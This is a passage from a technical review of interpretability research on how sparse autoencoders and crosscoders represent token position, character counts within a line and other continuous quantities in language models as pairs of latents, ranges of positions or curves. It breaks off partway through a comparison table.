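At a correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranks, but the latents in each group clearly stood out from the other dense latents.

Sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents are hard to tell apart because full stops and newlines tend to occur together. Some also respond to more than distance. One sentence-tracking latent in layer 5 activates most strongly at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. A paragraph-tracking latent in the same layer was unaffected by extra newlines the researchers inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks.

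The context-tracking latents are the closest counterpart to GPT-2's positional latents. In Gemma, they probably depend on the causal mask and the first token, as absolute position does in the rotary models that Ruscio and colleagues studied.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Most of the densest latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues call the two an antipodal pair and give each latent i a score:

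s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

Here e and d are the latents' encoder and decoder directions. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma.

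An SAE needs two latents for a line that extends both ways from its constant offset, because a latent's strength can't go below zero. Suppose the signal is z·u, where u is a fixed direction and z can be positive or negative. Two latents with decoder directions u and −u can reconstruct it with the strengths

f₁ = max(0, z) and f₂ = max(0, −z)

Only one of the two latents is active at a time. If z rises through the text, the second latent is active early and the first is active late.

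One latent would be enough if the SAE moved its offset to one end of the line, but the pair has a lower sparsity penalty. If z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average L1 is 1/2 for the pair and 1 for the single latent. The difference is smaller under L0. Firing lowers the total loss only where the squared strength exceeds λ, so with λ = 0.01 the pair is inactive on 10% of tokens and the single latent on 5%.

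*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes latents that behave like the two halves of such a pair, in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest latents were the same across SAEs trained in different ways. One fires more strongly as the text goes on and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more strongly earlier in the text, except at the first position, and is active on about 35%. Dense latents for position therefore also occur in models that aren't rotary, and GPT-2 has them in a later layer even though an SAE at its input divides position into ranges.

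The same paper suggests that latents with opposite directions may also result from partly failed training, with the rarer latent cancelling out unwanted activations of the more common one. Cancelling would require both to fire on the same token. But *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that most dense latents have an opposite that never fires on the same token as they do. For those pairs, the better explanation is that the two latents represent opposite ends of one line.

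The antipodal pairs probably also depend on the SAE's task of rebuilding activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, a related network that predicts the outputs of a model's feedforward blocks, and found no antipodal pairs. The two features with the most clearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14.

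### Do dense latents reflect the model or the training?

To test whether SAE training itself creates dense latents, Sun and colleagues first trained a TopK SAE on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a second SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

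The second SAE had far fewer dense latents than the other two, at both 16,384 and 32,768 total latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared. The number of dense latents also settled early in training.

This result is weak evidence about position in particular, because the researchers removed the subspace of all the dense latents at once. In the published SAE for layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents are partly aligned with directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction, and about 20% promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. The dense subspace in the last few layers also differs greatly from the one in the early layers, where sentence- and paragraph-tracking latents are most common.

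The test also cannot show the shape of a signal. If position followed a curve within the dense subspace, removing the subspace would delete the whole curve. The retrained SAE would then have no curve to represent, either with dense latents or with latents for ranges of positions.

The individual latents are less reliable than the subspace. According to the workshop paper, SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Sun and colleagues point out that dense latents are active together so often that latents mixing two real signals can reconstruct the activations as well as latents that separate them. A single latent might therefore combine distance from the last full stop with distance from the last newline.

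### Why one signal gets a pair and another gets ranges

If activations vary with position along a straight line through the SAE's offset, two latents with opposite directions can reconstruct that line exactly, and a third would not lower the error. Such a pair can also represent the main trend of a curve that mostly runs in one direction, but not a full turn of a helix. For a full turn, the sparsity penalty favours latents that each fire over a range of positions.

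A pair may fit the position signal in rotary models better than the one in GPT-2, since one direction could carry much of the long tail of early positions in LLaMA-7B. But a single pair would cover only one of the roughly nine dimensions that Song and Zhong estimated for Llama 2.

A weaker position signal also makes range latents less worthwhile. In the model of competition between latents, adding a range latent to n existing ones reduces the squared error in proportion to r²/n³, where r is the size of the position signal. If a latent for a rare word gives the same fixed gain in both language models, the best n is proportional to r^(2/3). Relative to the activation, Llama 2's position signal is roughly a sixth as large as GPT-2's, so a curve of the same shape would get about 30% as many range latents. This is only a rough guide to Gemma, whose position signal may have a different size and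 shape.

The choice also depends on how the SAE penalises frequent firing. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes an extra penalty to remove dense latents. A commenter objected that such latents might span a subspace that is dense in the model itself, and that the penalty could split them into rarer ones that look easier to interpret but describe the model less well. For position, the penalty could replace a pair with several ranges even though the model hasn't changed.

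### What the correlation test would miss

A rank correlation detects steady rises and falls, but a latent for a narrow range has neither. As an illustration, take a direction whose projection is high within one range of positions and random, but lower, everywhere else. If the range covers a share w of the text and its centre is a fraction m of the way through, the rank correlation with position is

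ρ = 6w(m − 1/2)

| Range in a text of 1,024 tokens | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0–511 | −0.75 |
| 0–49 | −0.14 |
| 200–299 | −0.15 |
| 500–599 | 0.02 |

Only the first of these would pass the 0.4 cutoff. No range covering less than about 16% of the text can reach it, wherever the range lies.

The test can also misclassify a range latent as a context-tracking one, because it uses the projection instead of the activation. Suppose the projection peaks at position 256 and falls steadily on both sides, with no noise. Its correlation with position is about −0.88, since three-quarters of the text comes after the peak. But if its threshold is high enough, the latent might fire only on a short range around position 256.

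Sun and colleagues tested only dense latents, so their test would have excluded many position-range latents. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a latent that fires on every token in one range must cover at least 103 positions to count as dense. The researchers took their firing frequencies from Neuronpedia, whose page for an SAE on the larger Gemma 2 9B lists prompts of only 128 tokens. If the frequencies for the 2B model also come from 128-token prompts, latents that fire only after position 128 would appear never to fire. The study is therefore not evidence that Gemma's SAEs lack position-range latents.

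### The search for ranges in rotary models

Nobody seems to have published a search for token-position ranges in SAEs trained on Pythia, Gemma, Llama or Qwen. The remark about Pythia in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* concerns how SAEs perform on long texts and doesn't describe their latents.

The closest evidence from language models concerns position within a line of text rather than token position. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for latents that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. It averaged each latent's activation at every position in the line and ranked the latents by how much these averages varied, a method that detects narrow peaks as well as steady trends. Among the top latents were one for Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near character 62 and one for Gemma 2 9B that peaks near character 69. SAEs trained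 on rotary models can thus learn latents for ranges of a position-like quantity. The same method would work for token position if applied to texts of a fixed length.

For position itself, the only direct comparison of learned and rotary encoding comes from image models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,840 latents on four models with learned position embeddings and found 18 to 24 positional latents in each. In their main model, nine latents each cover a band of one or two rows, and nine others each cover a band of one or two columns. These latents divide position into ranges, as in GPT-2, but in two dimensions.

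The bands are an important part of the main model's position signal. Setting all 20 of the model's positional latents to zero reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while setting 20 random latents to zero reduced it only to 99.1%. Across the four models, the positional latents fire on 14% to 31% of tokens, so they are also dense latents by Sun and colleagues' definition. Density therefore doesn't distinguish latents that belong to a pair from those that belong to a set of ranges.

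Mannes and colleagues found no latents in rotary image models as selective for position as those in models with learned embeddings. They measured a latent's row selectivity by dividing its average activation in its most active row by its average over the whole grid, and did the same for columns. A latent that fires evenly on two of the 14 rows scores 7, and one that fires on half the image scores 2. The positional latents in the models with learned embeddings averaged between 5.2 and 9.8. The highest score was 3.4 in one rotary model, equivalent to firing evenly on about four rows, and 1.8 in another, equivalent to about eight. Some of these latents may still depend on position, but over areas as broad as those the two halves of an antipodal pair would cover.

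The SAEs were less reliable on rotary models, which makes the null result harder to interpret. Mannes and colleagues measured how closely the similarity of two patches' activations correlates with the distance between the patches on the grid. Replacing one rotary model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised this correlation by up to 0.214, compared with changes of 0.062 and 0.065 in two models with learned embeddings. An SAE that distorts the spatial structure this much could also fail to find latents for it.

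Image models also have no causal mask, so they lack one of the main sources of absolute position information in rotary language models. In an early layer of the rotary image models, linear classifiers identified a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the image border but only 14% to 56% in the interior. Lequeu and colleagues likewise found little absolute position information in a rotary text model without a causal mask. The SAEs for Gemma and Llama were trained on activations with a stronger position signal, so they could contain features for ranges of positions even if SAEs for rotary image models do not.

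## Do features for position within a line of text show the same pattern?

The number of characters since the last line break is also a kind of position, but no position encoding supplies it. Tokens differ in length, so a model has to work out each token's length and add them up. If dictionaries also divide this count into ranges, GPT-2's position table can't be the only cause of the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues studied the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and based their argument for rippled curves on this work.

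A model needs the character count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the current count and check whether the next word fits in the space left. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability.

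### Ten latents for 150 counts

This study's dictionary is a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which the researchers call features. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activations of one layer, a crosscoder reconstructs those of several layers from one shared set of latents.

The researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents whose averages vary smoothly and strongly with the count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Two of the ten latents are active at any given count in most cases, and the latents that fire at higher counts cover wider ranges.

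This is the same tiling as at GPT-2's input, but much coarser. GPT-2's SAE has about 50 latents for 128 positions, while the crosscoder has ten for 150 counts, even though the crosscoder's dictionary is about 400 times as large. The two figures depend on different selection rules, so the comparison is rough. GPT-2's position signal is also unusually strong, which favours more latents.

To find the curve behind the latents, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these averages. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. A linear regression predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which is also possible when the curve is made of waves.

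Several attention heads build this curve together, using the last line break much as heads in a rotary model can use the first token to build a position signal. Each head attends to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the line break. In the first layer, each head's average output moves along a nearly straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

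Because the model computes the count from the text, unusual text can disrupt the count. The string "@@" marks locations in listings of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it as if it were a line break. Inserting it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of the next break.

### How neighbouring latents rebuild the curve

Between the peaks of two neighbouring latents, i and i + 1, the part of the reconstruction that depends on the count c is approximately

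x̂(c) ≈ f_i(c) d_i + f_{i+1}(c) d_{i+1}

As c increases, the first strength falls and the second rises, so the reconstruction moves from the direction d_i towards d_{i+1}. If the strengths changed linearly and kept the same total, the path would be a straight line. In Haiku they rise and fall more like sine waves, which bends the path outwards into an arc. For example, strengths of cos φ and sin φ on two perpendicular directions trace a quarter of a circle.

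Each arc lies in the plane of its two decoder directions. Near the peak of latent i + 1, latent i switches off and latent i + 2 switches on, so the path turns into a different plane. The true curve turns gradually, but the reconstruction does most of its turning near the peaks, which produces kinks.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the residual stream from the ten latents alone and averaging the result at each count. The reconstructed curve follows the true one closely, with mild kinks near the decoder directions. They compared it to a spline, which approximates a smooth curve by joining short, simple pieces. A few latents can do this well because the error falls quickly when two neighbours are active together.

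The comparison uses averages, so it could hide errors on individual tokens. The model's own count is also imprecise on individual tokens. Classifiers trained to read it from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

### Does the model use the curve?

The researchers first tested the subspace by setting its leading components to zero in one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect on Haiku's loss only when the next token was a line break.

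Removing a subspace can also delete unrelated information stored in the same directions. The researchers consider this less of a problem here because the character count is active on so many tokens that few other features could share its directions.

Their second experiment changed the count without deleting it. They used a text with 50-character lines that stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The word and its full stop need ten characters, so the model should break the line. The researchers then replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

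a′ = a − μ_42 + μ_c

They made this substitution in three adjacent early layers at the last token, with a matching change at the token before it. It altered the model's prediction of a line break, even when restricted to the six-dimensional subspace.

These experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses the information on the curve. They don't test whether it uses the ten ranges as separate units, because the researchers intervened on the subspace and not on individual latents.

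### Dictionary size and line width

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that all of them divided the count into very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. If tiling continued without limit, the larger dictionaries would have divided it into ever shorter ranges. They also found that the similarities between decoder directions were fairly consistent. They call the division canonical "in some sense" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, since no count can be lower than zero.

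They present this result as evidence against the runaway tiling that Michaud and colleagues considered possible. The result also differs from the slow growth that the allocation model predicts for GPT-2's input.

Variation in the strength of the signal may be part of the reason. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of an activation's projection onto the subspace as the model's confidence in its count, so points for the same count can lie at different distances from the origin. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial data, such variation stopped ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from tiling more finely. The two cases are only partly alike, because those SAEs probably learned a set of axes, while the crosscoder learned features for ranges of counts.

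The crosscoder does have three latents that cover roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters. One fires at every line width, another responds more to text with long lines, and the third responds more to tokens near the end of the line. The label "20 to 45 characters" would fit all three but miss these differences. Latents in GPT-2's later layers seem to mix position with other properties in a similar way. The figure of ten therefore leaves out some latents that depend on the count.

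### What the curve made visible

At each line break, Haiku also represents the width of the line that just ended. These widths follow their own curve, which the crosscoder again divides into ranges. To detect that a line is almost full, Haiku has to compare a point on the width curve with a point on the count curve.

Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make this comparison. The current token's query contains the count, and the key at an earlier line break contains the width. The head's query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The attention score is therefore highest when the line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for every line width.

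The researchers first found this mechanism as connections between individual latents. One of the strongest linked a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters with a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. With ten latents for width and ten for the count, a single head would have up to 100 such connections, and a reader would have to notice that their strengths depend mainly on the difference between the two numbers. In terms of the curves, a single rotation describes all of these connections.

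The output of a single boundary head is almost one-dimensional, and one such head responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that others must supply the missing curvature. They then found several heads in the same layer with different offsets, whose outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

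Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the latents and the curve are dual descriptions of the same object. The count can be read either from which latents fire and how strongly, or from a location on the curve. They also conclude that the latents impose a "complexity tax" on the reader, because a description that breaks a simple structure into many pieces and interactions may be true and still be needlessly complicated.

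The duality is well supported for the average representation, apart from the kinks and other reconstruction errors. But one description was easier to find than the other. The researchers began with probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't expected the model to represent line width only at line breaks. They used the latents to identify the right variables and tokens.

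Even then, reading the texts on which latents fired was not enough. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with controlled widths. Drawing the curve then required knowing the count at every token. This is easy for characters in a line but much harder for a concept nobody knows how to measure, so there may be no simple way to avoid the tax for such concepts.

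### How far the result extends

T-Tech repeated much of the analysis on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It trained a linear regression on each layer to predict the count, then ran a PCA on the average activations in the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | R² for the count | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
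| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with high R² also have smooth curves, but their signal peaks later than in Haiku, where it is already strong after layer 1. GPT-2 is the weakest, despite its strong signal for token position. Its largest version predicts only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suspects that the models' training data, including how much formatted text it contained, matters more than their size.

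T-Tech also examined SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. In each, the 20 latents that vary most with the count peak at positions spread across almost the whole line. Automatically generated labels for these latents often didn't mention their connection to the count.

Projecting the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents leaves the curve almost unchanged for Llama and Gemma, but changes it more for GPT-2. This is an easier test than the one on Haiku, because the space can contain the curve even if the latents' actual strengths don't reproduce it. All the lines had the same maximum width, so a latent whose activation appears to depend on distance from the start of the line might instead depend on distance to its end. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results are correlational.

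In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main components of the helix that represents the count in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's errors in placing line breaks rose sharply. Removing three random dimensions had little effect.

They then fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on any outputs. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied just the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the helix, so describing the helix alone would miss part of what determines the model's accuracy.

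Two curves also align in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that track how much of a sentence remains when the model has to write a given number of words. The same heads work on random strings of equal length. Their keys represent the target length and their queries represent the current position, on similar curves. In two of the heads, the curves line up best when the two numbers are about equal. The study didn't use a sparse dictionary, so it adds evidence for the geometry but not for the tiling.

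Some of the fragmentation may already exist in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a sparse dictionary that predicts a feedforward block's output from its input. Its layer 20 latents also divide the line into ranges of character counts. Of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks, seven each match a single neuron in the feedforward block that responds to a similar range. The ranges of these seven latents are therefore already present in the model's neurons and not just produced by the sparsity penalty.

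But the dictionary can add further pieces. In layer 21, two latents align with the same neuron and have slightly shifted ranges. A transcoder is also more likely than an SAE on the residual stream to reproduce neurons, because it is trained to approximate the block that contains them. The neurons may not matter much for line breaks, since removing neurons with such peaks lowered Gemma's accuracy only slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the count's subspace affects the model's predictions more in the first few layers, where the curve is closer to a compressed line than a spiral.

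## Do sparse autoencoders fragment continuous structure in general?

SAEs divide token position in GPT-2 and character count in Llama and Gemma into ranges. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire asked whether this happens to continuous quantities in general. They defined what it means for an SAE to represent a curve well, proved that this is possible under certain conditions, and ran tests on artificial data and on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama SAEs usually spread a curve over more latents than it has dimensions.

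### What it means to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = Σ m_i, summed over the manifolds i in S

Each m_i is a point on manifold i, and S is the small subset of manifolds active in this activation. For example, a sentence about a cold Tuesday might contribute one point on a temperature curve and one on a circle of weekdays. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the usual SAE assumption that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions.

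Let q be the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains a manifold. A circle has q = 2 and a helix has q = 3, although one number is enough to locate a point on either. An SAE captures the manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed group G of at most q latents such that

‖x − Σ f_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in G

for every point x on the manifold. As before, f_i is a latent's activation and d_i is its decoder direction. The group has to be small, and the same group has to work everywhere on the manifold.

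The recovery theorem states that capture follows from four conditions:

- The dictionary contains q latents whose decoder directions span the space around the manifold.
- No two decoder directions in the dictionary are too similar. The absolute value of their cosine similarity must be below 1/(2q − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with a small error.
- An idealised encoder, which picks latents one at a time according to how much of the remaining activation they explain, computes the code.

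The capture is then accurate to within an amount proportional to the reconstruction error. In outline, each point has an exact code that uses only the q spanning latents. Any other accurate code differs from it by a combination of latents that almost cancels out. Dissimilar directions can only cancel if their strengths are small, so dropping the latents outside the group hardly changes the reconstruction.

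The similarity condition is very strict. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, and any third latent in the circle's plane would be too similar to one of the first two, so the theorem rules out tiling by assumption. It also rules out antipodal pairs, which Sun and colleagues found among most of the densest latents in Gemma. GPT-2's position signal has an estimated rank of about 11, which gives a limit of 0.048. Two random directions in 768 dimensions exceed that limit almost one time in five. The theorem shows that capture is compatible with sparse coding, but not that training is likely to produce it.

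Unlike an ordinary SAE, the idealised encoder can also use negative strengths. With non-negative strengths, a circle centred on the SAE's offset needs at least three latents. An SAE with the four-latent code therefore fails to capture the circle under the strict definition, even though it reconstructs every point perfectly.

### Shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, nearly separate sets of latents cover different stretches of the manifold, so moving along a curve turns one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, the sets for nearby points overlap heavily, and no group of q latents accounts for the whole manifold.

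On a temperature scale, a shattered code might have one latent for each ten-degree interval. A diluted code might have five latents active at any given temperature, each covering its own broad range. A diluted code often has about ten times as many latents as dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability. Shattering at least preserves the order of the curve, because each latent covers one stretch and its neighbours cover the adjacent ones. GPT-2's position latents at layer 0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for character count are closer to shattering than to dilution.

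### A test with known manifolds

The artificial data contained 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six variants of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). The researchers scaled all 48 to the same average size and placed each in a randomly oriented subspace. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise.

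They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, using nine values of k from 3 to 25. To test for capture, they selected a few latents for each manifold, set the rest to zero and measured how much of the manifold's contribution the selected latents could reconstruct. A score near 1 with only q latents would indicate capture.

The scores were highest near k = 4 and fell on both sides. With a smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared latents and the SAE fragmented each manifold across them. With a larger k, the SAE used more latents on each manifold, many of them redundant, and individual latents became less specific.

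Even at k = 4, where the score is best, the SAE may not capture the manifolds well. The manifolds have an average q of about 2.6, so reconstructing four of them exactly from fixed groups takes 10 or 11 active latents. With k = 4, only one latent per manifold is active on average, too few for a whole group to fire at every point. The evidence that the score declines below k = 4 also comes from a single setting, k = 3. Another measure from the same experiment, based on which latents fire together, separates the manifolds most clearly at k between about 8 and 16. An intermediate budget is probably best, but its exact value depends on the measure.

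For a real model, nobody knows how many manifolds are active at once, so there is no direct way to choose the right k.

### Fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B

For the test on a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five designs: a standard SAE with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of on each token. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the activation on its own. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the analysis focused on SAEs that explained at least about 85% of the variance.

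To obtain the curves, the researchers filled in templates such as "They are {age} years old." with different values and recorded the activation at the last token. To check that the model uses these curves, they gradually shifted an activation from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

None of the designs achieved compact capture. As the researchers allowed more latents per manifold, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They classify this as dilution. Some of the excess is unavoidable with non-negative strengths, since a code with two latents per axis needs twice as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. The published curve averages over manifolds and designs, so it can't show whether some quantities came close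 to capture.

The activations of the top latents rise and fall smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges of years. Most SAEs also learned latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year. The last-digit latents may simply be responding to a token, since Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so "1985" ends with the separate token "5".

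Weekdays have a similar problem as evidence, because they are seven different words. A latent for each one is a reasonable description and not clearly a fragment of something continuous. The latents do divide the space around the circle into regions for different days. As Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts, TopK SAEs separate the days by angle and L1 SAEs separate them by flat boundaries.

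Temperature is a better example. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same work, a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at low temperatures, and a latent for extreme heat fires at high ones.

The closest quantity to position is sentence length, which the researchers measured on 5,000 texts from Wikipedia. If the model received each sentence on its own, the sentence's length in tokens is the position of its last token. The SAEs reconstructed the sentence-length curve piece by piece, with individual latents contributing to local regions. The latents also responded to more than one thing, as position latents in GPT-2's later layers seem to. The piecewise reconstruction suggests that SAEs for a rotary language model can divide token position into ranges, but long sentences also differ from short ones in content, which the experiment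 didn't hold constant.

### Is fragmentation a failure?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that fragmentation could explain three common complaints about SAEs: individual latents are hard to interpret, steering a model with a single latent is unreliable, and SAEs trained on the same data learn different dictionaries. Their experiments are relevant to all three complaints but do not directly test whether fragmentation causes any of them.

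| Complaint | Related experiment | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents mislead | Latents respond to limited parts of a curve | Whether people or automated labels misinterpret them |
| Steering one latent is unreliable | Moving activations along a curve changes the output smoothly | Steering with one latent |
| Dictionaries differ between runs | Latents differ between SAE designs | Repeated training of the same design |

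Misleading labels are the most plausible of the three. Someone who reads only the label "Cold weather and its effects" would not learn that the model has a temperature scale, or that the latent for extreme heat is part of it.

The argument about steering is geometrically sound. Suppose a quantity follows a circle of radius 1, and a latent's direction is 60 degrees away from the current activation. Adding that direction with strength 1 turns the activation by only 30 degrees and moves it to 1.73 times the circle's radius. Increasing the strength turns the activation closer to 60 degrees but moves it even farther off the circle. Turning the old latent off while turning the new one on would avoid this, but someone would think to do that only if they knew the two latents belonged together. It is unknown how much this contributes to the failures other researchers have reported.

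Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested the instability between runs more directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialisation. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents from different runs spanned nearly the same subspace, so the SAEs seem to have described the same structure with different latents.

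This agrees with the explanation Bhalla and colleagues proposed, but it isn't specific to curves. The shared subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, far more than any single curve needs. The unstable latents fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, and mostly respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

The matching rule would also miss the instability that a tiled curve should produce. If an SAE places four or more latents evenly around a circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71, so two SAEs could divide the circle at entirely different places and all their latents would still count as stable. This might be one reason Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty, which always rewards tiling on a circle.

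SAEs also have trouble when the data contains no curves. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 straight directions, so the data satisfied the SAEs' main assumption. No design recovered the features perfectly. When individual latents were used to detect features, the best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 penalizes both missed detections and false alarms. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97.

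*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, although a TopK SAE recovered them almost perfectly in one setting. Curved geometry may make SAEs harder to interpret, but it can't be the only source of their problems.

### How much of the geometry survives

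Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with low reconstruction error preserves a curve's geometry somewhere in its code, and their comparison between SAEs supports this. When they matched the latents of different SAEs by decoder direction, they found weak agreement. Matching by activations on random text gave slightly more consistent results but still no clear agreement. On points from a single manifold, however, the codes agreed strongly. The SAEs had divided the manifolds differently while preserving much the same arrangement of points.

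A few latents can be enough to show this arrangement. For weekdays and for colours, the researchers selected three latents and projected the original activations onto the space spanned by their decoder directions, where the continuous shape was clearly visible. Reconstructing the shape from the latents' own activations was less faithful, so the activation strengths lost some of the information that the directions captured.

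Range latents can be read as a group, as neuroscientists read place cells in the hippocampus. Each place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and the combination of active cells indicates where the animal is. Range latents can similarly serve as local coordinates, which is close to Gurnee and colleagues' view of latents and curves as dual descriptions. Goodfire also concludes that SAEs remain useful if people keep their limits in mind.

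The argument from low reconstruction error is weaker for faint signals. In Llama 2, position accounts for roughly 4% of the variance at most, so an SAE could explain 85% of the variance and still lose the position signal. The argument works much better for GPT-2, where that signal is far stronger.

Even if the geometry survives, a list of labelled latents doesn't convey it. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this point with a thought experiment. It starts with an SAE that has perfect reconstruction and a perfect label for every latent, then constructs a new activation space in which the same latents fire on the same texts but their directions are random and nearly perpendicular. The weekdays would no longer lie on a circle in the right order, and a model that relied on that order couldn't use the new space. Yet under the superposition hypothesis,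 nothing important should be missing apart from correlations between features, because the exact directions have no further meaning.

The same applies to GPT-2's position latents. Shuffling their decoder directions would leave labels such as "positions 40 to 60" unchanged while destroying the helix. An attention head could then no longer use one rotation to find a token a fixed distance back.

Apollo Research's post describes three possible remedies: separate explanations for each geometric pattern, a general theory of how features are arranged that supplements superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. In the last case, SAE latents might resemble clusters in a space of sentence meanings, such as a cluster of sentences about boats and another of sentences about blue things. These clusters would result from how the space is organised and would not be its basic units.

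### Is the single direction to blame?

Bhalla and colleagues attribute fragmentation to a mismatch between curved manifolds and latents that each have only one direction. If they are right, giving each unit several directions should reduce it. In the follow-up *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, tested block-sparse featurizers, which group latents into small blocks and apply the sparsity constraint to whole blocks. Within an active block, the latents' strengths can vary freely and be negative, so a single block can represent an entire circle.

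On artificial mixtures of manifolds, the best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In a separate test with 128 features, half of them straight, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found smaller differences:

| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
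|---|---|---|
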